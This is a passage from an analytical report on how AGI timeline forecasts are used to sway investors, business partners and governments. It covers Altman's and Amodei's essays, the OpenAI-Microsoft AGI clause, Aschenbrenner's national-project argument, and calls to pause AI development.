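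The objection is weaker for people who can easily go back. A software engineer who spends a year on AI safety will probably remain employable, and staying in an ordinary job also relies on an assumption about when transformative AI will arrive. 80,000 Hours does not treat 2030 as certain, and its *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) includes four reasons why long timelines are still possible. For the medical student, though, the chance of being hired and the difficulty of returning may matter more than whether the median forecast is 2030 or 2035. Funders who want such people to move quickly could take on part of the risk by offering longer contracts or paying for retraining if the work ends.

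## Forecasts addressed to investors and business partners

People who invest in AI companies, unlike donors to AI safety, expect their money back. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals spend billions of dollars on chips and data centres years before these can pay for themselves. The investors who fund this spending want to know how long they will have to wait, which gives executives a financial reason to talk about when transformative AI will arrive.

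### What an early date is worth

An investor who wants a return of r a year can afford to pay at most

P / (1 + r)<sup>T</sup>

today for a payment of P that will arrive in T years. Suppose a company needs $30 billion to build an AI that would earn its investors $100 billion, and the investors want 20 percent a year because the project is risky. If the $100 billion will arrive in five years, it is worth about $40 billion today, so they should invest. If it will take ten years, it is worth only about $16 billion, and they should refuse.

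A short wait also means the company has to raise less money to cover its losses. But a date can be too early to help, because executives who promise AGI by next year will soon have to explain why it has not arrived. A wait of 20 years would make the $100 billion worth less than $3 billion today. A company that cared only about raising money would probably name a date several years away, or a vague one.

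Investors most need to know when profits will arrive, which may be well after AGI does. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that AGI could arrive and "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", only with faster growth. Early AGI could even hurt a company's investors if a rival builds it first, or if competition passes most of the gains on to customers.

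### Two essays from 2024

In *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, Altman predicted "massive prosperity" and wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)", though it might take longer. Siegler calculated in *An AI Call to Arms* that 3,000 days would end in December 2032, but that the period could extend to February 2052 because anything short of 10,000 days could count as "a few thousand". The headline of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, made the wait sound shorter by adding "just".

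Altman asked for more chips and energy, and warned that without them countries would fight wars over AI and mostly rich people would use it. Siegler takes this as an appeal to governments, timed for a debate at the United Nations. Altman did not ask anyone to buy shares in OpenAI, but investors were probably listening, because the company was then trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion, as the news site TechSpot pointed out. The timing is weak evidence that fundraising was his motive. OpenAI has sought or received very large sums every year since 2023, so almost any forecast by its chief executive would fall close to a funding deal.

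The forecast in Altman's essay supports his request, but it also depends on that request being met. He described the route to the Intelligence Age as "paved with compute, energy, and human will", so superintelligence would presumably take longer if nobody built the data centres. The forecast may therefore be partly self-fulfilling, if it helps to attract the chips and power it depends on.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace* the following month. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive "as early as 2026" but might take much longer. He then set timing aside and considered what could happen in the five to ten years after its arrival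 if everything went right.

Amodei expected AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He estimated that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and thought that such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing method derived from the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it for general gene editing, which suggests that they lacked insight more than laboratory equipment.

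Adding five to ten years to 2026, the earliest date Amodei considered possible for powerful AI, gives 2031 to 2036 for the defeat of most diseases. Amodei did not make this forecast, which combines his earliest date with the best outcome he could imagine. An investor who used 2031 as the expected date would be paying a price that assumes the best case.

Amodei did not ask for money either. He wrote that AI companies that dwell on the technology's benefits can "come off like propagandists", and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", financial slang for promoting one's own investments. He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people needed hope as well as fear.

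### How the essays persuade

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds the same four rhetorical moves in both essays. The first, which Barkett calls "self-exemption", is to reject the role of prophet and then make prophecies. Amodei, for example, criticises AI leaders who talk like a prophet "leading their people to salvation", then describes a doubling of the human lifespan.

In "teleological naturalization", a writer presents AGI as the next stage of history, which hides that companies and investors are choosing to build it. Altman, for example, lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and puts the Intelligence Age next.

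"Qualified acknowledgment" means admitting a risk and quickly returning to optimism. Altman, for example, expects significant changes in the labour market, both good and bad, but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do".

The last move Barkett describes, "implicit indispensability", makes a company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Amodei mentions Anthropic only a few times and does not discuss its revenue, investors or competitors. But the future he describes requires powerful AI, and Anthropic is one of the few companies trying to build it.

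The evidence for some of these moves is weaker than for others. Barkett writes that both essays open with self-exemption, but the example from Altman comes late in the essay. It fits qualified acknowledgment better, because it is an admission that AI "will not be an entirely positive story". Amodei's admissions do affect his predictions. He predicts that AI would take five to ten years to transform the world, rather than days, because experiments and clinical trials take time.

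Barkett concludes that the rivals write so similarly partly because both are companies that need public trust for a technology few outsiders understand. That is possible, but Barkett chose two essays of the same kind from the same few weeks, and acknowledges that the comparison lacks a suitable contrasting case. A better test would include optimistic essays by people who have no company to promote. If those essays used the same rhetorical techniques, the techniques would reflect optimism about technology in general.

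Pérez-Urbina coded both essays and rated Altman's as strongly and one-sidedly trusting of technology. Pérez-Urbina classes Amodei's as "benign techno-optimism", in which the writer has very high hopes but also proposes solutions that do not rely on technology and denies that progress is automatic. Both findings may be correct, since two writers can use the same devices and still differ in how much doubt they allow.

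Neither analysis shows that the essays attracted any money. Barkett says that close reading cannot establish whether an audience accepts, resists or reinterprets a text. Large investors can see accounts, customer numbers and private demonstrations, so an essay may influence them less than the public.

### Whether anyone can check the promises

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI attracts money because its promises are so hard to test. Ordinary hype is about a particular product and usually fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" rests on promises to transform civilisation at some uncertain time. Nobody can verify these promises now, so they can keep attracting attention and investment for much longer.

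Vagueness can help a company raise money in two ways. Investors with different interests can each imagine the use that suits them, such as new medicines or cheaper office work. If one use disappoints, promoters can also move on to another. A company that promises a better form of insulin cannot do this if the drug fails.

This describes some of the statements well. Altman's claim that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now" has no date, and his few thousand days could last until 2052. But other forecasts are much easier to check, including some that Belsunces Gonçalves lists. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. In 2025 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. Both dates are only a few years away, though people may still disagree about what counts as AGI.

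Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026" is only partly testable. He described powerful AI in enough detail to test a system against the description. But he gave no probability for 2026, so he would not have been wrong if powerful AI failed to arrive that year. A single forecast of 50 percent cannot be proved wrong either, although researchers can score a forecaster who makes many such forecasts.

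Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI as an "ever-receding" horizon. If that were true of forecasts in general, the expected wait would stay about the same from year to year. The median wait forecast on Metaculus has instead shrunk by decades since 2020, though that forecast may be wrong.

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that AGI is "not technically feasible". Belsunces Gonçalves first describes feasibility as strongly controversial, and even cites researchers who think language models already amount to AGI, but later treats the question as settled. Several of the sceptical works cited date from 2019 and 2020. Since then, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove, and AI has taken over part of Anthropic's research and development. These achievements do not meet the strictest definitions of AGI, but they make it very hard to maintain that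 AGI is impossible.

The idea of deep hype can hold without that premise. A promise may be too vague for investors to rely on even if something like it eventually comes true. Someone who invested in 1996 because computers would one day hold conversations would have been right about the technology but could still have lost the whole investment.

### The money since 2023

The sums companies have promised to OpenAI, or planned to spend with it, have grown greatly. The table combines figures from Belsunces Gonçalves, TechSpot, Microsoft (2025) and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a publication that covers Microsoft.

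| Date | Deal | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | $10 billion |
| September 2024 | Funding that OpenAI was seeking | $6 billion to $6.5 billion |
| January 2025 | Stargate, a plan by several companies to build AI infrastructure | $500 billion |
| April 2025 | Funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank | Up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion |
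| October 2025 | Computing services that OpenAI agreed to buy from Microsoft | A further $250 billion |
| By April 2026 | Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI | $50 billion |

Adding these figures together would be misleading because some are investments in OpenAI, one is a construction plan and one is a purchase by OpenAI. Amounts described as "up to" or "planned" may also be more than the company eventually pays.

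Investors' valuation of OpenAI also rose quickly. In October 2025 Microsoft valued its stake of roughly 27 percent at about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company, two-thirds more than in April.

Belsunces Gonçalves reports that OpenAI's April 2025 funding round was explicitly intended to fund AGI research, so expectations about AGI were clearly part of the case for investing. It is much harder to say how large a part, because OpenAI also had a very popular product in ChatGPT, and an investor could have expected it to grow into a profitable business without AGI.

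Some investors also have a reason to invest that does not depend on AGI. When Amazon announced its $50 billion plan, OpenAI said it planned to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's own AI chips. Microsoft, a major shareholder, also sells computing services to OpenAI. Both companies can earn money from these sales even if AGI is decades away, as long as OpenAI can pay its bills. SoftBank is in a different position if it mainly needs its shares to rise in value.

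### AGI as a contract term

For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows this condition through the companies' announcements. In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

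This meant OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would gain from a late declaration. The partners therefore needed a precise test. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but this definition was too loose to settle an expensive dispute.

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total.

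The profit test protected investors by letting them keep their rights until the technology could repay them, but it was a poor measure of intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion by selling advertisements alongside an ordinary chatbot, while a system that outperformed every scientist might be too expensive to run at a profit. The words "able to generate" were also open to dispute, because someone would have to estimate profits that OpenAI had not yet made.

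In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which would make a premature declaration harder. Windows Central mentioned earlier claims that OpenAI had considered making one to get out of the deal, based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" in 2025, according to Lockwood, although his company's largest partnership still depended on it.

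Microsoft (2026) announced another set of terms in April, six months after the panel.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | Continues through 2030 whatever happens to the technology, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Last through 2032, even after AGI | Last through 2032 but are no longer exclusive |
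| Where OpenAI can sell access for software developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Through any company's cloud |

Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. Suppose OpenAI earned $100 billion a year and the panel verified AGI at the end of 2028. Microsoft would have had no claim on later revenue under the 2025 terms, but under the new terms it could receive another $40 billion for 2029 and 2030, unless the payments reached the cap first. If AGI arrived in 2035 instead, Microsoft would be worse off under the new terms, because its share would have ended in 2030.

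A company that was sure AGI would arrive by 2028 would therefore want the new terms more than one that expected it in 2035. But we can't infer Microsoft's forecast from this, because the companies changed several other terms at the same time, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The companies replaced a milestone that nobody could define well with fixed dates. The simplest explanation is that both wanted to know what they would owe without first agreeing on whether a machine was generally intelligent.

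### Whether self-interest discredits a forecast

Many critics argue that AI executives forecast AGI because the forecasts help their companies. On this view, promises of AGI attract investors, and warnings about it distract governments from the harm that existing products do.

*AGI Hype*, an online essay, explains why a company might want governments to focus on AGI. If governments write rules mainly for AGI and it never arrives, companies can sell ordinary AI with few restrictions in areas such as copyright and transparency. If AGI does arrive, it will probably destroy today's business models anyway, so companies have less reason to care about the rules. This argument assumes that rules for AGI would leave ordinary AI alone, which may not be true. A law requiring companies to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits would also apply to the models they sell now.

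Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with American cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking and decided to respond by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood public debate with possible future risks. The comparison is limited because the cigarette makers cast doubt on the dangers of their product, while AI executives insist on the dangers of theirs. Internal documents later revealed how much the cigarette makers had known. Critics of AI companies would need similar documents to show that executives privately disbelieve their own forecasts.

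The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observes that the people who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Some of them could be sincere despite the appearance of hypocrisy. Someone who believes that AGI is coming anyway may want careful people to build it first, though this belief also serves the interests of anyone who runs an AI company.

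A forecast that benefits a company can still be correct, although the company's own word for it deserves little weight. A commenter on *AGI Hype* wrote that they still thought AGI was imminent, even though dishonest people have an incentive to predict it. The essay acknowledges that nobody can present evidence of the executives' intentions. It recommends weighing research from across the field instead of relying on Altman's word, which is good advice whatever his motives are.

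People outside the companies share some of the executives' expectations. Most forecasters on Metaculus presumably have no financial stake in OpenAI, yet their median date for AGI is also less than ten years away. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also consider AGI a realistic prospect, but not within the next few years. Some of the outsiders' confidence may come from the companies, just as the engineers who worked on membranes took one another's interest as evidence.

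In March 2025 Tech Policy Press cited a survey of 475 AI researchers as a reason to doubt that AGI was near. *AGI Hype* reports the survey's main result, that 76 percent thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But the question was only about scaling, so researchers could still have expected a new method to succeed soon. The survey also predates most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

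Warnings can also cost a company money by frightening customers, making it harder to hire, and giving politicians a reason to restrict the product. If Amodei's call to slow the development of the most capable models succeeded, it would probably delay some of Anthropic's revenue. The loss may be small if every competitor has to slow down equally, because the leading companies would keep their lead. A company also loses little if nobody acts on its warning, and some investors may take a warning that a model is dangerously powerful mainly as a sign that the model is capable.

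Investors can learn more from statements that would be expensive to get wrong. An executive who writes in a personal essay that AI may soon cure most diseases risks some embarrassment, but a company that misleads investors in share-offering documents, such as those Anthropic has prepared, may have to pay them damages.

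## Forecasts addressed to governments

Unlike donors and investors, governments can spend tax revenue on a national AI programme, decide which countries may buy advanced chips, and punish companies that break safety rules. People who expect transformative AI soon ask governments to race to develop it, prepare for it or regulate it, and sometimes all three at once.

A forecast's effect on government policy is hard to show because officials usually act for several reasons. The best evidence would be a record of officials changing a plan because they had changed their minds about when transformative AI would arrive. Without such a record, the best option is to compare what forecasters requested with what governments did, and ask whether other reasons explain the governments' actions equally well.

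### The argument for a national AGI project

The best-known argument for racing appears in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner starts from two trends. The computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding roughly another threefold, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He argued that another four years of such gains, plus changes that turn chatbots into agents, made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

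Hundreds of millions of copies of that AGI could then do AI research, and might make a decade of progress in a year or less. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by 2030 and thought it would probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete within a few years. He argued that a lead of months could decide a war, so the United States could not leave the technology to start-ups that Chinese spies could easily steal from, or let a chief executive command it.

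In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner describes this mainly as a prediction, not a recommendation. But he adds that if the project is inevitable, "earlier seems better", because officials will need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and learn the subject. He also makes direct requests, including one for the country to "radically lock down the AI labs" before key breakthroughs leak, which he expected within 12 to 24 months. Predicting that the government will do something anyway is a persuasive way to ask for it, since officials then only have to decide when to start.

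Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government AGI project is also less certain than it sounds. He calls AGI by 2027 plausible, but says the later steps "will" happen. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* disputes the comparison with the atomic bomb. If AGI becomes a general input to thousands of products, a government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the industry that supplies it. Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing than to nationalisation. This is more realistic, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because a large defence contract might count as the project.

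A forecast that AGI will arrive very soon can also weaken the case for a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that data centres built with today's supply chains might contain Chinese components designed for spying or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years. If AGI is three years away and a trustworthy supply chain is five years away, the government has to accept a project that is either late or compromised. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, adds that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving development to companies.

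### The commission's proposal and what followed

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the top recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which made 32 recommendations according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

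The commission defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system as good as a typical person would meet the first part, but the second comes close to describing superintelligence. Officials running the programme could therefore disagree about whether it had achieved AGI.

The commission's recommendation also gives no date for AGI. Its urgency comes from competition with China. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios in *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. He expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies and said the commission had left the details to the executive branch. His reasoning is similar to that of the membrane engineers, who joined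 in because their competitors were interested. His argument requires evidence that China is racing for AGI and that getting there first would bring a lasting advantage, but it doesn't require a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2027.

Some people credited Aschenbrenner with the proposal. In the forum discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one commenter wrote that many important people had read the essays, and another pointed out that Ivanka Trump had shared them online. The order of events fits this explanation, but the commission's job is to study competition with China, so it could easily have reached the idea without him.

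On 21 May 2026, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compared the essays with events. The government had not carried out most of these proposals by then. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coalition to build AGI. The government had also loosened its chip export controls. Dubach found that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had been much more accurate, and called the political verdict provisional because some deadlines fall in 2027 or later.

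Several of the government's actions resemble parts of the plan. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI for scientific research, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the programme aims to speed up science, not to build AGI. The State Department's Pax Silica initiative brings countries together to strengthen the AI supply chain, a much smaller step than jointly developing superintelligence. The largest construction plan, Stargate, belongs to private companies.

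In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also warned that he could use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. This Cold War law lets the government compel companies to accept contracts. Aschenbrenner had predicted this kind of state control, but Hegseth's warning arose from a dispute over the terms of a Pentagon contract, and he could have wanted better terms whether or not he believed that AGI was near.

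The commission has since widened its focus. In its 2025 report, it urged Congress to fund an initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by a commission working group, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but concentrates on Chinese factories. Manufacturers there can run open models on fairly modest hardware, and using them generates industrial data that help improve the next models. If this is how China gains its advantage, the United States could build AGI first and still fall behind in manufacturing.

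### Whether there is time to regulate

Aschenbrenner uses short timelines to argue against relying on regulation. He thinks rules might suit slow AI development, but expects an intelligence explosion to be more like a war, with the situation changing every week. Officials might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety tests, just as they learn that China has stolen the previous model.

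In December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was coming soon and urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI.

A legislature cannot pass a new law every week, as Aschenbrenner says, but it can decide in advance who may stop a training run, what evidence they need and how quickly a company must comply. Central banks and public health agencies already use standing powers in emergencies that move too fast for legislation. An early forecast date is therefore a reason to give an existing agency emergency powers now rather than set up a new regulator. The national project would face the same problem of speed, since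 its managers would also need legal authority and trained staff before the crisis began.

### Anthropic's requests to the White House

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic answered a request for advice from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing a national plan for AI. The company expected powerful AI, able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027.

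Anthropic's main requests were for 50 gigawatts of new domestic power for AI by 2027, closer cooperation between AI laboratories and intelligence agencies, and stricter controls on chip exports. It also asked the government to test AI models for national security risks.

The forecast supports some of these requests better than others. If a model will soon be extremely valuable, protecting it from theft is urgent. The forecast supports the request for 50 gigawatts less directly. If powerful AI arrives in early 2027, power stations that open later that year will be too late to help create it, but companies could use them to run it for millions of customers. The case for more energy therefore depends as much on expected demand as on the arrival date.

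The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. The plan supports faster permits for data centres and testing models for security risks. In April 2025, the government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, but it reversed this decision within months.

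Anthropic used the same forecast to support all its requests, so the forecast cannot explain why the government accepted some and rejected others. Commercial interests are a better explanation. Faster construction suited AI companies, energy companies and chipmakers, whereas export controls would have reduced Nvidia's sales. The AI Now Institute similarly observes in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that American industrial policy ran parallel to the lobbying of companies such as OpenAI. The forecast may still have made officials more willing to act quickly on requests they already liked. Anthropic also stood to gain from most of its requests, including export controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors.

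### What RAND asked agencies to do

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, published in April 2026, recommends that governments improve their ability to judge forecasts. It identifies several weaknesses in current methods. Too few predictions about AI have been settled to show which forecasters' probabilities are reliable. Companies train models until they score well on standard tests, which then stop being informative, often within two years. Outsiders cannot continuously track what unreleased models can do, and few people independently check the models of AI progress that influence investors and governments.

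RAND's researchers used language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of their first draft, and had to correct invented citations, outdated facts and overconfident statements. While they were writing, four companies released major new models within 25 days. The researchers argue that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

Three of the review's eight recommendations are mainly for American policymakers:

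- **Plan for scenarios.** Agencies should prepare for early AGI as they prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.
- **Choose triggers in advance.** An agency should decide which events would make it revise its plans.
- **Ask conditional questions.** Forecasters should estimate how a decision, such as a change in investment or diplomacy, would alter what happens.

The other five recommendations concern better forecasting. They include paying for a wider range of methods, having independent experts look for flaws in the most influential models, and funding tests that developers cannot see beforehand. Sarma and colleagues want research agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the defence agency DARPA to support this work, and they want companies to track how much of their own research is done by AI.

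The triggers are the most useful of these ideas, because they let an agency prepare without choosing a date. One suggested trigger is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure had reached 26 percent by August 2026, so this could happen soon, at least at one company. But an agency that needs two years to prepare would gain little from a trigger that is met only six months before it must be ready. It would have to use an earlier sign, such as the first 5 percent, and accept more false alarms.

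Sarma and colleagues take the shift in AGI forecasts towards earlier dates as a reason for urgency, though they do not endorse any forecast. If agencies follow their advice, the results should be easy to recognise, for example in published triggers or contracts for independent tests. Better forecasting would be worth having even if AGI were decades away.

### A forecast in a European budget speech

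Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, adopted a forecast as an official expectation at a conference on the European Union's budget in May 2025. She said that when officials negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

Von der Leyen was arguing that the European Union's next seven-year budget should leave more room for unexpected events. If expectations about AI can change by more than 20 years during one budget, nobody can know in advance what the money should buy. This argument would hold even if the forecast for 2026 were wrong, since a mistaken forecast is also evidence that technology is hard to predict.

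The Commission nevertheless told governments and the public that it expected AI to approach human reasoning within about 18 months. When asked for evidence, it cited statements by technology executives, including Amodei and Altman. In November 2025, dozens of scientists signed an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim. They described the executives' statements as marketing and argued that the Commission should have consulted independent scientists.

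The forecast also became firmer as it spread. In 2024 Amodei had given 2026 only as an early possibility. By March 2025 Anthropic was telling the White House to expect powerful AI by early 2027, and two months later von der Leyen said "we expect" and gave only the year. Her milestone, approaching human reasoning, is a lower bar than Amodei's, matching Nobel Prize winners, so she may have been claiming less about AI than he had. But she left out the uncertainty he had originally expressed.

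The scientists' argument about the evidence was strong. An official who relies on a company's forecast should say where it comes from and compare it with other estimates. In 2025, forecasts ranged from the next few years to the middle of the century. Von der Leyen could have cited this range to make the same case for flexibility.

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, with fewer separate programmes and more freedom to move money between them. The forecast probably had little influence on the proposal. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine had already forced the EU to change its spending plans, and either would have been enough reason to want a more flexible budget.

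### How officials have received recent forecasts

It is much easier to document that officials have read or repeated a forecast than that they have acted on it. Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that something fitting the description of AGI would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*. The newsletter NextWave AI mentions reports that Vance alluded to the scenario when discussing competition with China.

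When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance worried that China would not pause too. Kokotajlo and colleagues had described a race with China as a route to disaster, but Vance could accept much of their account of the danger and still draw a different lesson. It is therefore hard to predict what officials will do just from knowing that they have read a forecast.

Some of these texts may have been popular in Washington because they expressed what people there already feared. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes *AI 2027* as a compact statement of concerns that are widespread among defence thinkers, such as whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. An article from Marine Corps University, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, says that strategists laughed at AI futurists until recently, but that AI researchers and defence specialists now urge policymakers to take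 them seriously. Neither work shows how much of this change came from the forecasts and how much from progress in AI.

The forecasts of November 2026 reached government readers quickly. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) told readers of Nextgov, a news site for federal technology officials, that superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". Sanders made his appeal to Congress about two weeks later. He could have been responding to the new forecasts, but many politicians were already worried. On 3 November, for example, Senator Jon Ossoff used his victory speech to attack technology leaders who warn that their own products could cause human extinction while they "dig bunkers for themselves".

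The American government's recent use of the word "superintelligence" is not evidence that it has accepted these forecasts. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a change the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as the start of a new era. But the order applies the new name to everything federal law already called artificial intelligence, including any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals that people set, such as a program that recommends films.

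The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Until officials settle on a narrower meaning, references to superintelligence in federal documents will mostly reflect the change of vocabulary rather than belief in superintelligence. Giella reported that California's governor told state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use the new term only for models at or near true superintelligence.

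### Present harms and early warnings

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI has distorted what governments do. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve every problem can take priority over other solutions. Talk of AGI can also give governments an excuse to neglect the harm existing AI does, as if the race for AGI could not be stopped.

AI Now gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has argued that people are not organised well enough to solve climate change, so building data centres for AI offers the better chance. This argument depends heavily on when AGI arrives. The data centres produce emissions now, and if AGI takes until 2050, the climate will have warmed for another quarter of a century before it can help. The argument also assumes that the obstacle is a lack of technology, when governments have often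 failed to use the solutions they already have.

AI Now also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion. Its supporters hoped for new military abilities and feared that Japan would come to dominate AI, but the programme failed to meet its own goals. Its failure is a useful warning for anyone proposing a new Manhattan Project, because fear of a rival made the programme attractive even though it was not feasible. The failure is weaker evidence about AI today. AI Now sees a parallel in how both the programme and current AI rely on more computing power and data, but that approach has since produced systems far beyond anything the programme achieved.

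The institute's survey evidence is also dated. Most AI researchers in the 2025 survey doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI, and 84 percent also thought neural networks, the technology behind today's large models, were insufficient. This answer has the same limits as the one about scaling.

The main reply to AI Now is that governments need time to prepare. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz argues that AI companies may be wrong to expect superintelligence soon, but the possibility alone could destabilise relations between countries, so governments need a realistic plan. Sarma and colleagues advise planning for scenarios for similar reasons.

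This reply justifies paying attention to AGI, but not giving it priority over everything else. A ministry can monitor advanced models and also enforce the law against an employer whose hiring software discriminates. Whether attention to AGI crowds out such work depends on staff, budgets and time in the legislature. AI Now's examples show people using AGI to dismiss other concerns, but proving that governments did less as a result would require comparing their work on present harms before and after they became interested in AGI.

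AI Now's criticism applies most clearly when officials repeat executives' forecasts, as the European Commission did. An early-warning system could have the same weakness, because the most important figures, such as how much AI research is now done by AI, come from the companies. Inspectors with a legal right to check those figures could make the warnings more reliable. They could also examine how the companies' existing products affect users.

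## Calls to pause, slow or limit AI development

People who think AI is becoming dangerous often ask companies or governments to stop or slow its development. A precise request needs a trigger that starts the restriction and an end condition that lifts it. Either can be a date, an event or a measured AI ability.

### Demands that need no forecast

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories were responding to GPT-4's abilities and did not predict when AGI would arrive. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but no leading company paused.

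Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He compared studying alignment with the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The signatories of the 2023 call for a pause wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. Amodei's objection applies more strongly to research, which requires models worth studying, than to setting up inspections, which takes years regardless of what the models can do.

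In October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 can support this as easily as someone who expects it in 2028. If superintelligence were 30 years away, the ban would not stop companies from building anything they could otherwise build before then. A pause in training large models, by contrast, would delay useful products immediately, so its supporters need better evidence that the danger is near.

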